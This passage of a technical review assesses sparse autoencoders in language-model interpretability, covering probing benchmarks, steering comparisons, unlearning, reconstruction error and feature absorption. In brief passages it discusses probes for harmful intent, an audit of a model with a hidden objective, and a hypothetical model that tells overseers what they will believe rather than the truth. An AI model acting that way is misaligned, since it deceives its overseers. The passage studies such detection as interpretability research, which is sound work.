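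Marks also denied that sparse probing tests whether latents are clean. Chanin (2026) checked this directly in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, using artificial data in which he knew the true concepts. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs and ranked them by how closely their directions matched the true concepts, then by how well sparse probes did on their latents. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.76 for probes that used four latents to find a single concept, so sparse probing does measure something about the quality of latents. The correlation was only 0.23 for concepts that the SAEs had no room to represent.

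Sparse probing is a coarse measure, though. With 16 latents, probes for single concepts were over 99% accurate on almost every SAE, while the average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also doesn't test the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each latent had the wrong one, the average accuracy of sparse probes on Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets stayed at 0.881. These results support using sparse probes to compare one SAE with another, but they don't show that a clean SAE must beat a linear probe, which was the point in dispute.

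### Nanda's reply and the two lessons of a good baseline

Nanda replied to Marks mainly that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He also pointed to the size of the gap and to the other failures and flaws that had helped change his mind.

Of these points, the gap is the weakest evidence about SAEs. Nanda acknowledged that harmful intent might not be one of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might leave the same gap. The gap still counts against using SAEs to catch harmful prompts, because someone with that goal has little reason to care why the latents do worse.

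The reader who raised the information argument suggested telling the two cases apart by testing whether a latent predicts the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. If the model's own notion of harm agreed with the benchmark's 98% of the time, a latent for that notion would score below a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, but it might still predict the model's behaviour well. The reader thought failure on such a test would be more damning for SAEs.

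Marks agreed that poor reconstruction and unclean latents should lower people's opinion of SAEs if they had expected better. He was more careful about cases where simple baselines beat SAEs, which he thought could support two conclusions. The task may have been easier than it looked, so an SAE's earlier success at it is weaker evidence for SAEs. Interpretability may also beat simpler methods less often than people had thought, which would make the whole field less valuable.

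Marks thought that whether a successful baseline counts against SAEs or against interpretability as a whole depends on the baseline. When linear probes proved able to expose accidental patterns in a dataset, as SAEs can, he thought this mostly shifted credit from SAEs to another interpretability method. But when searching the training data by meaning did well in an audit of a model with a hidden objective, he thought the result counted almost entirely against interpretability as a whole. He grouped the harmful-intent probe with the search because DeepMind used it only for its classifications and did not study its direction to learn about the model, so he did not consider it an interpretability method.

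The drawback of this defence is that it protects SAEs by spreading the blame over the whole field. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, replied that he had indeed become less hopeful about interpretability in general, and that he still thought SAEs had produced too little for the effort put into them. Marks's distinction does matter, however, for DeepMind's decision to move from SAEs to other interpretability work. If the probing result counts equally against both, the case for that move has to rest on the flaws found in the latents and on SAEs' other failures.

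### Whether better probes would have won

One could also accept probing as a fair test but blame how the researchers built the SAE probes. In their main tests, Kantamneni and colleagues read the latents only on the last token of each text. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had used the whole prompt in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024) and got better results.

The Anthropic team trained classifiers on SAE latents and on raw activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. The training prompts were synthetic, and the team tested the classifiers on other synthetic sets and on a set they called "human". They max-pooled the latents, taking each one's highest value anywhere in the prompt. They also gave the SAEs extra biology text during training. On the synthetic sets, the classifiers using latents did about as well as those using raw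 activations, or slightly better. On the human set, with an SAE of a million latents trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the classifiers using raw activations did slightly better.

Latents did best on prompts that the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. The classifier on latents had an AUC of 0.96 on these prompts, against 0.90 for the one on raw activations. The "living room" latent had failed on French, but a classifier that can draw on many latents doesn't have to depend on one that responds only to English.

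Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat their results as preliminary, like those shared at a lab meeting. Max-pooling gave the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt as reading only the last token did. They thought the classifier might have overfitted the synthetic data as a result, which would explain why reading only the last token worked better on the human set.

Max-pooling also suits latents better than raw activations. In the two-neuron example, suppose one token carries the first concept and the next token carries the second, each at strength 2. The activations are (2, 0) and then (−1, 1.73). The highest value of each latent is (2, 2, 0), which matches the strengths of both concepts. The highest value of each neuron is (2, 1.73), which has a component of only about 0.5 along the second concept's direction, instead of 2. Bricken and colleagues had pooled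 the raw activations this way for their baseline, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method worked poorly.

To see how much the baseline mattered, Kantamneni and colleagues tried pooling on 60 of their datasets. When both sides read only the last token, SAE probes had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the latents, while the baselines still read only the last token, raised this to 19.6%. The researchers then trained a probe on the raw activations that could also use the whole prompt:

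$$\text{score}=\sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot x_t),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot x_s}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector on token $t$. In this method, called attention pooling, training adjusts $q$, which determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$, which determines what the probe reads from it. Once the SAE probes and the baselines could each use either a last-token or a whole-prompt version, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

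More than half of the gain from pooling had therefore come from comparing SAE probes with baselines that saw less of the text. Some of the gain remained, but the final comparison was still uneven, because the probe on raw activations learned how to weight each token while the probe on latents used a fixed rule, taking the maximum across tokens. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention pooling might help both. DeepMind's team found little benefit from max-pooling in its own experiment, perhaps because the model had already gathered its information about harmful intent at the token that ends the user's turn.

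The task may matter as much as the pooling. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes SAE probes that detect personal information in messages handled by AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. The developers trained the probes on synthetic data, and the SAE probes generalised to real data much better than other probes did. Latents don't always help a classifier move from synthetic to real text, however. In Anthropic's experiment, they fell slightly behind on the human set.

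*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (October 2026) compares latents with raw coordinates from singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix. It removes one advantage of the linear probe, its thousands of adjustable weights, by using labels only to select from each set. The raw coordinates did better in all 18 settings, by between 0.0002 and 0.18 of AUC. However, the SAEs were small, with 1,024 latents each, and the two sides had different numbers of candidates to choose from. Marks could also answer that a raw coordinate may add up dozens of concepts, which is an advantage for a label spread over 40 concepts that a clean latent for one concept cannot have.

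## Steering, unlearning and the choice of latents

A probe only reads a model's activations. Steering changes them while the model runs, so it tests the hope that adjusting a latent will change the model's output in the way its description suggests. The usual method adds the latent's decoder direction $d_i$ to the activations on every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the latent's highest recorded activation, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used a close variant of this method. The demonstration did not establish how often steering works for an ordinary latent, or whether it works better than asking the model to talk about bridges.

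### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with the alternatives on a large scale, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were descriptions of Gemma Scope latents from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, so each concept came with a latent that ought to represent it. Methods that need labels were given 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

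They measured detection by AUC on new texts, some of which used a related word in the wrong sense. For steering, each method had to work the concept into the model's answers to everyday instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($C$), addressing the instruction ($I$) and being fluent ($F$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$S=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

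A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. This penalizes steering that is too weak to bring in the concept or so strong that it produces gibberish, which are the two ways it tends to fail. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the one that scored best on five instructions and reported its score on five others.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
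| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting here means giving the model an instruction, written by another model, to include the concept. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction per concept from labelled examples and trains it jointly for detection and steering. Difference of means subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average activations with it.

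For steering, SAE latents scored less than a fifth as high as prompting. They also lost to difference of means, but less decisively, with difference of means doing better on about 59% of concepts. The gap to prompting was wider in the larger model, where prompting improved a great deal and SAE steering hardly changed. No model in the comparison had more than 9 billion parameters, so the gap may be even wider for current models.

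The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the SAE latent that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly but steering did not. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be bad at steering a model towards it, whether or not the direction comes from an SAE.

Wu and colleagues partly blame Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions, which tend to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. If a description was wrong, the benchmark tested whether the latent could produce something it had never represented.

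### Removing dangerous knowledge

A few months earlier, Farrell, Lau and Conmy had tried to use latents to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Gemma models (*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, 2024). They tested each model only on multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. They picked latents that were often active on hazardous biology text and rarely active on Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these latents became active, they set it to a fixed negative value. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect.

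Changing a single latent could be enough to change an answer. One latent responded to text about evolution and natural selection. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, forcing it down to about −20 moved the model from over 99% confidence in the right answer to over 99% confidence in a wrong one, with very little effect on ordinary text. Removing more of the knowledge took more latents. With 10 to 50 of them, the method could lower the biology score about as far as RMU, an existing finetuning method. It damaged answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but appeared to damage the model's predictions of web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to change a lot. Others have kept trying, in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and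 *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

In a control experiment, Farrell and colleagues used the chosen latents to determine when to intervene, but pushed the activations along the directions of other latents, picked at random. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed much less knowledge than pushing along the chosen latents' own directions. In the older Gemma-2B, it worked just as well. Apparently, the biology latents in that model were useful only for detecting when to intervene, and any large push would have disrupted the model.

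### Latents that respond and latents that act

Both studies had chosen latents by the texts that activate them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that this method picks the wrong latents, because a latent can be active on a concept without making the model produce it. They proposed one score for how a latent responds to a concept in the input and another for its effect on the model's output.

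Both scores start from the latent's decoder direction. Multiplying it by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into next-token predictions gives the tokens that the direction most favours, and Arad and colleagues kept the top 20. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the latent which are also among those 20. For the output score, they ran the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the latent strongly amplified, and looked at whichever of the 20 tokens ranked highest in the model's prediction:

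$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

Here $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is large, the bracket is close to 1 for any plausible next token. The score is therefore roughly how much probability the latent can give to the tokens it promotes most.

One latent in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, which activated on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Weak steering with it had no effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A latent in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Input scores were highest in early layers and output scores in late ones, and few latents scored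 high on both.

Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The average steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but only part of it came from selecting latents. They also used different instructions and a different model as the judge, and their unfiltered latents already scored 0.293 and 0.387. Filtering raised those scores by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

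The filtered latents scored well above AxBench's published results for difference of means at both layers, and above ReFT-r1 at layer 31. Prompting still scored about twice as high, at 1.07. Filtering closed about a third of the gap between the unfiltered latents and prompting at layer 20, and about an eighth at layer 31.

Even that favours SAEs, because the filter drops concepts whose latents fail instead of finding better latents for them. The published baselines are averages over all 500 concepts, while the filtered SAE score covers only those whose latents passed, and nobody reran the baselines on that subset. In a separate experiment, even a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. This kind of selection needs no labelled examples, but it is little help to someone who wants to steer towards a concept that failed the filter.

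### Predicting which latents will steer

If latents with clear descriptions also steered well, one could choose them by reading the descriptions. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three models. They scored each SAE's interpretability by auto-interpretation and its steering as in AxBench. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.298. In about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE also steered better, compared with 50% expected by chance.

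Wang and colleagues also proposed selecting latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This rule needs no labels and doesn't require the latent to favour particular tokens. On Gemma-2-9B it raised the average steering score from 0.142 to 0.289, compared with 0.255 for Arad and colleagues' output score. The gains were larger on two smaller models. However, they tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept whichever steered best, so a user who had to choose in advance would probably do worse. Among the selected latents, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

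The descriptions may be incomplete because they cover only what activates a latent. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that describes separately what a latent responds to and what it promotes. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the latents where both were reliable. For instance, a latent might respond to cats and promote words like "cute". Choosing latents with the agent's help gave better steering on AxBench than choosing them by the output score.

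In the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) of Anthropic describe two units from a cross-layer transcoder, in which units feed into several later layers. Both units were active on the word "green" and favoured green-related tokens. When the researchers asked the language model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first unit changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second did not change it. The second unit connected mainly to later units for colour codes in software. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this unit changed the answer to the code for blue.

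To test whether such connections are useful in general, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking units, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the units in each group by how likely each was to be the one that worked. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each unit. Adding the downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and adding the favoured tokens improved it to 0.355. The connections helped, but ten groups is a small sample, and even the best score is closer to random than to perfect. Goel and colleagues presented the work as an informal lab note.

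These methods all assume that a latent has a characteristic, predictable effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found that this is rarely strictly true. They distinguished latents tied to a fact, such as which country a city is in, from latents tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. A copying latent should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so no single direction in the model's output can describe what it does. They removed each latent in many contexts and compared how the model's predictions changed. The changes pointed consistently in one direction for only 3 of 239 latents tied to operations, and for 25 of the 10,632 fact-related latents with enough data to analyse.

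In one task, removing nine of the latents tied to operations together still cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine comparable latents left it at about 94%. A latent can therefore matter to a computation and still be useless as a steering direction. But the experiment covered one layer of one small model, and removing a latent is a much gentler intervention than steering. Farrell and colleagues had found that zeroing a latent may do nothing where a large change to its activation has a strong effect.

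### Steering with labelled examples

The more successful recent methods for steering towards a concept chosen in advance use labels to select latents. This gives up the main practical advantage of SAEs, that they can be trained without labels, so the fair comparison is with other methods that use the same labels.

SAEs do fairly well against difference of means on those terms. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) passes labelled examples through an SAE, keeps only the latents that best separate the two classes, and then takes the difference of means. On Llama-3.1-8B, this steered better than plain difference of means for five of six concepts, including sycophancy, using the best of four settings for each. With 50 test prompts per concept, some of these differences amount to only a few answers. *Enhancing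 SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) also compares SAE methods with difference of means, on two models and three tasks. The best SAE method won in five of the six combinations. Its largest lead was in controlling sentiment in Llama-2-7B, where it succeeded 67% of the time, against 45% for difference of means and 38% with no steering.

Neither of these comparisons includes prompting. The methods also tend to combine many latents, often hundreds or thousands. The results are good evidence that an SAE can clean up a supervised steering vector, but the original hope was that one readable latent would control one concept.

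In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) kept to single latents and offered what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums whose users tag posts by topic. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags those latents best predicted, then steered with the 50 best matches per forum. The latents did about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline on several forums, but prompting still did better.

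The tie with LoRA is less impressive than it looks, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's own concepts and not on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, which suggests that the tags were easier targets and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The concepts were again limited to those that had a good latent.

Jørgensen and Hansen also used Arad and colleagues' output score to select latents, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. Latents chosen only because they were active on the right posts still tended to steer towards the right topic. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AxBench's main mistake was choosing latents by what activates them, and suggests that the problem may have been the poor descriptions that Wu and colleagues had suspected. But Wu and colleagues had also used labels to choose latents,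 and steering didn't improve. The two studies differed in their data, their SAEs and how they set the steering strength, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for production. They describe it as "*controlled* damage of the subject model" and doubt that it can match prompting in a model trained to follow instructions. They see more use for it in research, as a way to check a latent's label. If amplifying a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model talk about baseball, the label is probably not just an accident of the texts used to choose it.

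## Unexplained error and the argument from scale

Probing and steering experiments mostly test a few latents at a time. In a complete decomposition, the latents together would have to account for everything in the activations, but all the SAEs that researchers have trained on real language models leave part of the activations unexplained. Some defenders expect larger SAEs to explain most of that part. Others think SAEs can be useful even if much of it stays unexplained.

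### Measuring what is missing

The reconstruction error on a token is the difference between the activations and the SAE's version of them, $x - \hat{x}$. Researchers usually report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the average every time. In the example of three concepts in two dimensions, the SAE rebuilt the vector for a pair of concepts at half its proper length. The error was therefore half as long as the original vector, and squaring gives an FVU of 0.25 for such cases if the average is zero. Templeton and colleagues reported that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, which is an FVU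 of at most 0.35.

FVU counts every part of the activations equally, although the model may depend on a small part and ignore a larger one. To allow for this, researchers run the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at one layer and measure how much worse it predicts text. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, express the result as the share of the loss recovered:

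$$\frac{H^{*}-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the prediction loss of the intact model, $H^{*}$ is the loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction, and $H_0$ is the loss when every activation at that layer is zero. Zeroing a layer can raise the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. If the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 2.2 with the SAE and 12.0 with zeros, the share of loss recovered is 98%.

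Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% on this measure. They preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss. By that standard, GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstruction predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The 10% figure is a much better guide to what the SAE loses, but it covers only one layer and text fragments of only 64 tokens, which Gao and colleagues thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Two models with the same loss can also have different abilities, so the figure doesn't show which of GPT-4's abilities suffered.

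### What the error contains

If the error consists of concepts that don't have a latent yet, a larger SAE should reduce it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for evidence of this in SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. ("Dark matter" is their name for the unexplained part.) Using about 247,000 activation vectors, they fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the activations, and split the error in two:

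$$x-\hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x-\hat{x}-Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Missing latents tend to produce linear error. Suppose a model stores two concepts along separate axes and the SAE has a latent for only one of them. The error is then the component of the activations along the other axis, which a linear map can compute from the activations.

The three-concept example produces the other kind of error. That SAE has all the right directions and makes no error when a concept appears alone. A linear map that correctly predicts zero error for each concept alone must also predict zero for a pair, but the SAE gets pairs wrong. Adding a latent for a fourth concept would not help, because the example has only three.

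In the real models, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. As SAEs got wider, the total error shrank, and so did the proportion of it that the map could predict. With L0 held fixed, the nonlinear error hardly changed in the middle layers, even at widths of up to a million latents. In other layers it fell somewhat, though there were fewer SAEs to compare. Widening an SAE therefore seems to remove mainly the linear error.

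Engels and colleagues also looked for other differences between the two kinds of error by training a new SAE on each. The differences were modest. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Adding either kind of error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the amount added, so at least some of the nonlinear error affects those predictions.

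Larger SAEs also mostly did worst on the same tokens as smaller ones, although their overall error was lower. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a constant gave a good prediction of a large SAE's error on that token.

A slower and more accurate encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. This fits Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding that a better encoder could not make up for badly learned directions. Outputs from SAEs on earlier parts of the model predicted up to about 10% of the total error. Engels and colleagues concluded that there was room to make SAEs "better, not just bigger". However, their forecast for larger SAEs depends on the nonlinear error staying constant beyond the sizes they could test.

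### What more latents buy

The argument from scale combines three claims: larger SAEs reconstruct activations better, they have latents for rarer concepts, and they are more useful. The evidence is strongest for better reconstruction. In 2024 both Anthropic and OpenAI found that their training losses fell smoothly as they spent more compute, following what machine-learning researchers call a scaling law. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the FVU of SAEs on GPT-4, given the number of latents $n$ and the number active on each token, $k$. With $k=128$, their formula reduces to approximately

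$$\mathrm{FVU}(n)\approx 2.14\,n^{-0.22}+0.18$$

This gives 0.28 for a million latents, 0.23 for 16 million and 0.20 for a billion, if the fit holds that far. The predicted value can't go below 0.18, because the last term doesn't depend on $n$. Gao and colleagues were not sure such a floor should exist, but including one made the formula fit much better. They suggested that the activations might contain unstructured noise, or some structure other than sparse concepts.

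The improvement also takes much more compute. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training an SAE on GPT-4 grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so going from one million to 16 million latents takes about $16^{1.65}$, or nearly 100, times as much. This lowers the unexplained share from 28% to 23%. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error, so an SAE large enough for GPT-4 might be too small for its successors.

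The claim about rare concepts also has good support, because Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger SAEs. But some of the latents in their SAEs were "dead", meaning that they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million, which left the largest SAE with only about 12 million working latents. This was largely an engineering problem, since OpenAI changed the training procedure and had only 7% dead latents in its 16-million-latent SAE.

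The later *Gemma Scope 2* collection extends SAEs to more models and layers, but not to larger numbers of latents. Its widest SAEs have about a million latents and cover four layers of each Gemma 3 model. Google DeepMind found that wider SAEs reconstructed activations better, but that width had no significant effect on how interpretable the latents were. The collection's technical paper still lists as open problems how much SAEs miss, how much this matters in practice, and whether there is a "dark matter" of truly nonlinear concepts.

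A latent for a rare concept is of little use if it is unreliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often latents stayed active when a text was reworded but kept its meaning. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, raising $k$ as they increased the number of latents from 3,072 to 12,288. Common latents remained reliable. Rare latents, active on between 0.5% and 5% of activation vectors, stayed active 65.0% of the time in the smallest SAEs and 58.5% in the largest.

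The researchers varied the two settings separately and found that $k$ was the cause. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 cut the figure for rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7%, while changing the number of latents made almost no difference. With a larger $k$, many rare latents barely make it into the top $k$, so a slight rewording can push them out. Raising $k$ is also one of the easiest ways to reduce reconstruction error, so lower error can come with less reliable latents.

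This result is less damaging to the argument from scale than it may look, since adding latents without raising $k$ did little harm. A change to the training objective also recovered almost nine percentage points. Some of the latents may have been representing particular words, in which case they should have switched off when the wording changed. But Huang and colleagues excluded latents active on less than 0.5% of vectors, because there were too few examples to measure them well. That would exclude latents for the very rare concepts for which Templeton and colleagues wanted huge SAEs.

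### Whether larger SAEs are more useful

The 113 probing datasets offer one test of usefulness. In their preliminary run, Kantamneni and colleagues tried all the available Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-9B and found that the number of latents was "relatively unimportant" to how well a probe worked. Allowing more active latents per token, or giving the probe more latents to use, helped more. A larger SAE is evidently not much better at detecting concepts like those in these datasets, such as whether an athlete plays basketball. But many of those concepts are common enough that a small SAE may already have suitable latents, so the datasets are a weak test of whether adding latents for rare concepts helps.

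Better designs might succeed where size alone does not. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs dating from October 2023 to December 2024, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow latents together. All the SAEs had about 16,000 latents and were trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. For each design, they used the L0 setting that gave the best average AUC with 16-latent probes. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the variation among SAEs was much larger than the improvement.

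Karvonen and colleagues tested design and size more broadly, training over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and scoring them on eight measures. Larger SAEs recovered more of the model's loss and had latents that were easier to describe. For most designs, however, larger SAEs separated concepts less well and showed more feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases where a more specific one fires instead. Matryoshka SAEs were the main exception. They reconstructed activations slightly less well than the best designs but separated concepts better, and this advantage grew with size.

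One of the separation tests starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a person's gender when it is supposed to identify their profession. The tester finds the latents most closely tied to gender and sets them to zero. If they capture gender fully and little else, the classifier should identify professions more accurately. Most SAE designs did worse on this test as they grew. Since zeroing a fixed number of latents removes a smaller share of a larger SAE, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test, zeroing different numbers of latents, and the decline persisted.

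These comparisons may be unfair to the larger SAEs, because Karvonen and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of text, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger SAEs need more. They estimated that for GPT-2 the number of tokens needed to finish training grows as $n^{0.6}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so an SAE with 16 times as many latents needs about five times as many tokens.

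The reliability of the tests is a bigger problem. Chanin audited six of SAEBench's measures in 2026 and advised against using the one about irrelevant cues. When he zeroed 500 latents, scores on this test fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. When he zeroed only ten, scores still fell for two of the four SAEs he followed over a long training run. Lower scores for larger SAEs on this test are therefore weak evidence that larger SAEs are worse. The audit did not cover the absorption measure, which is meant to diagnose one particular fault, so it gives no reason to dismiss the absorption result.

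Chanin found that sparse probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets was the most reliable of the measures, but it still had trouble distinguishing similar SAEs. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, from different random starting points. When he compared them using 16-latent probes, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds. Kantamneni and colleagues had also used 16-latent probes to compare the eight designs, so their test could have missed a small improvement. It probably did not miss a large one, because the same measure did distinguish SAEs that differed more.

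Reconstruction is much easier to measure precisely. Only seven of the 34 scores that Chanin analysed could distinguish the four Matryoshka variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. This helps explain why researchers kept improving reconstruction while struggling to show that SAEs were becoming more useful. The existing tests don't rule out that larger or newer SAEs are more useful, but they provide little evidence for it.

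### Whether partial understanding is enough

Sam Marks defended SAEs without relying on scale. In the discussion beneath DeepMind's post, he wrote that he had long doubted whether exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability would be much more useful than the approximate kind. He argued that if interpretability will ever be useful, then "shitty, vague interpretability should already be useful". Another participant had compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that need not be the true ones. Marks was happy to accept the comparison, since he had been treating SAEs as a tool for "fancy clustering" that loosely connects its clusters to what happens inside the model.

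On this view, a permanent floor on reconstruction error would not matter much. Templeton and colleagues learned something from the internal-conflict latent even though their sparse autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

However, this defence means giving up on enumerative safety, which approximate interpretability can't deliver. Marks acknowledged that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs as a step towards it, and agreed that these people "probably do have a big update to make".

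His claim also makes it harder to excuse present failures. If vague interpretability should already be useful, then a lack of uses today is evidence that interpretability will never be useful. A defender who accepts this can't also argue that SAEs have disappointed only because they are still too small. Nanda had complained that good uses were too hard to find. Marks answered that researchers had chosen tasks where interpretability had little realistic chance of adding anything.

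Marks thought most of the expected value of interpretability would come from overseeing parts of a model's reasoning for which nobody can collect the right data. He attributed only about 35% to finding problems that nobody had anticipated. Suppose one model gives its best estimate of the correct answer, while another gives its best prediction of what people will think is correct. If the people labelling the examples can't tell when their labels are wrong, both models will look equally good, and a probe trained on those labels may learn either mechanism. An SAE might have separate latents for the two mechanisms, which a person could tell apart by looking at when each is active.

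Another commenter doubted this problem would come up much in practice if people put as much effort into building datasets as into interpretability. Marks and his critics therefore disagree partly about how often good labels will be unavailable, and measuring reconstruction error cannot settle that question.

Even for tasks like these, the SAE has to capture the right part of the activations. DeepMind's probe on reconstructed activations lost little performance on familiar prompts and much more on unfamiliar ones, so the average error can be small even when the loss is large on the inputs that matter. SAE users can at least measure the error on a given token by comparing the reconstruction with the original activations. That would show them that something is missing, but not whether it is the concept they are looking for.

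## Split, absorbed and unstable latents

A latent can fail to fire on its own concept even when the reconstruction is perfect, so reconstruction error can't detect the failure. This can happen through feature absorption, when a more specific latent fires in place of a general one on some of the general latent's cases. A related effect is feature splitting, where a concept that has one latent in a small SAE gets several narrower ones in a larger SAE.

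Splitting by itself does little harm. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with two latents for tokens that begin with L, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. Anyone who wants both kinds of token can use both latents. Absorption is harder to deal with, because a user would have no reason to guess which tokens the latent misses.

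### The latent that missed "short"

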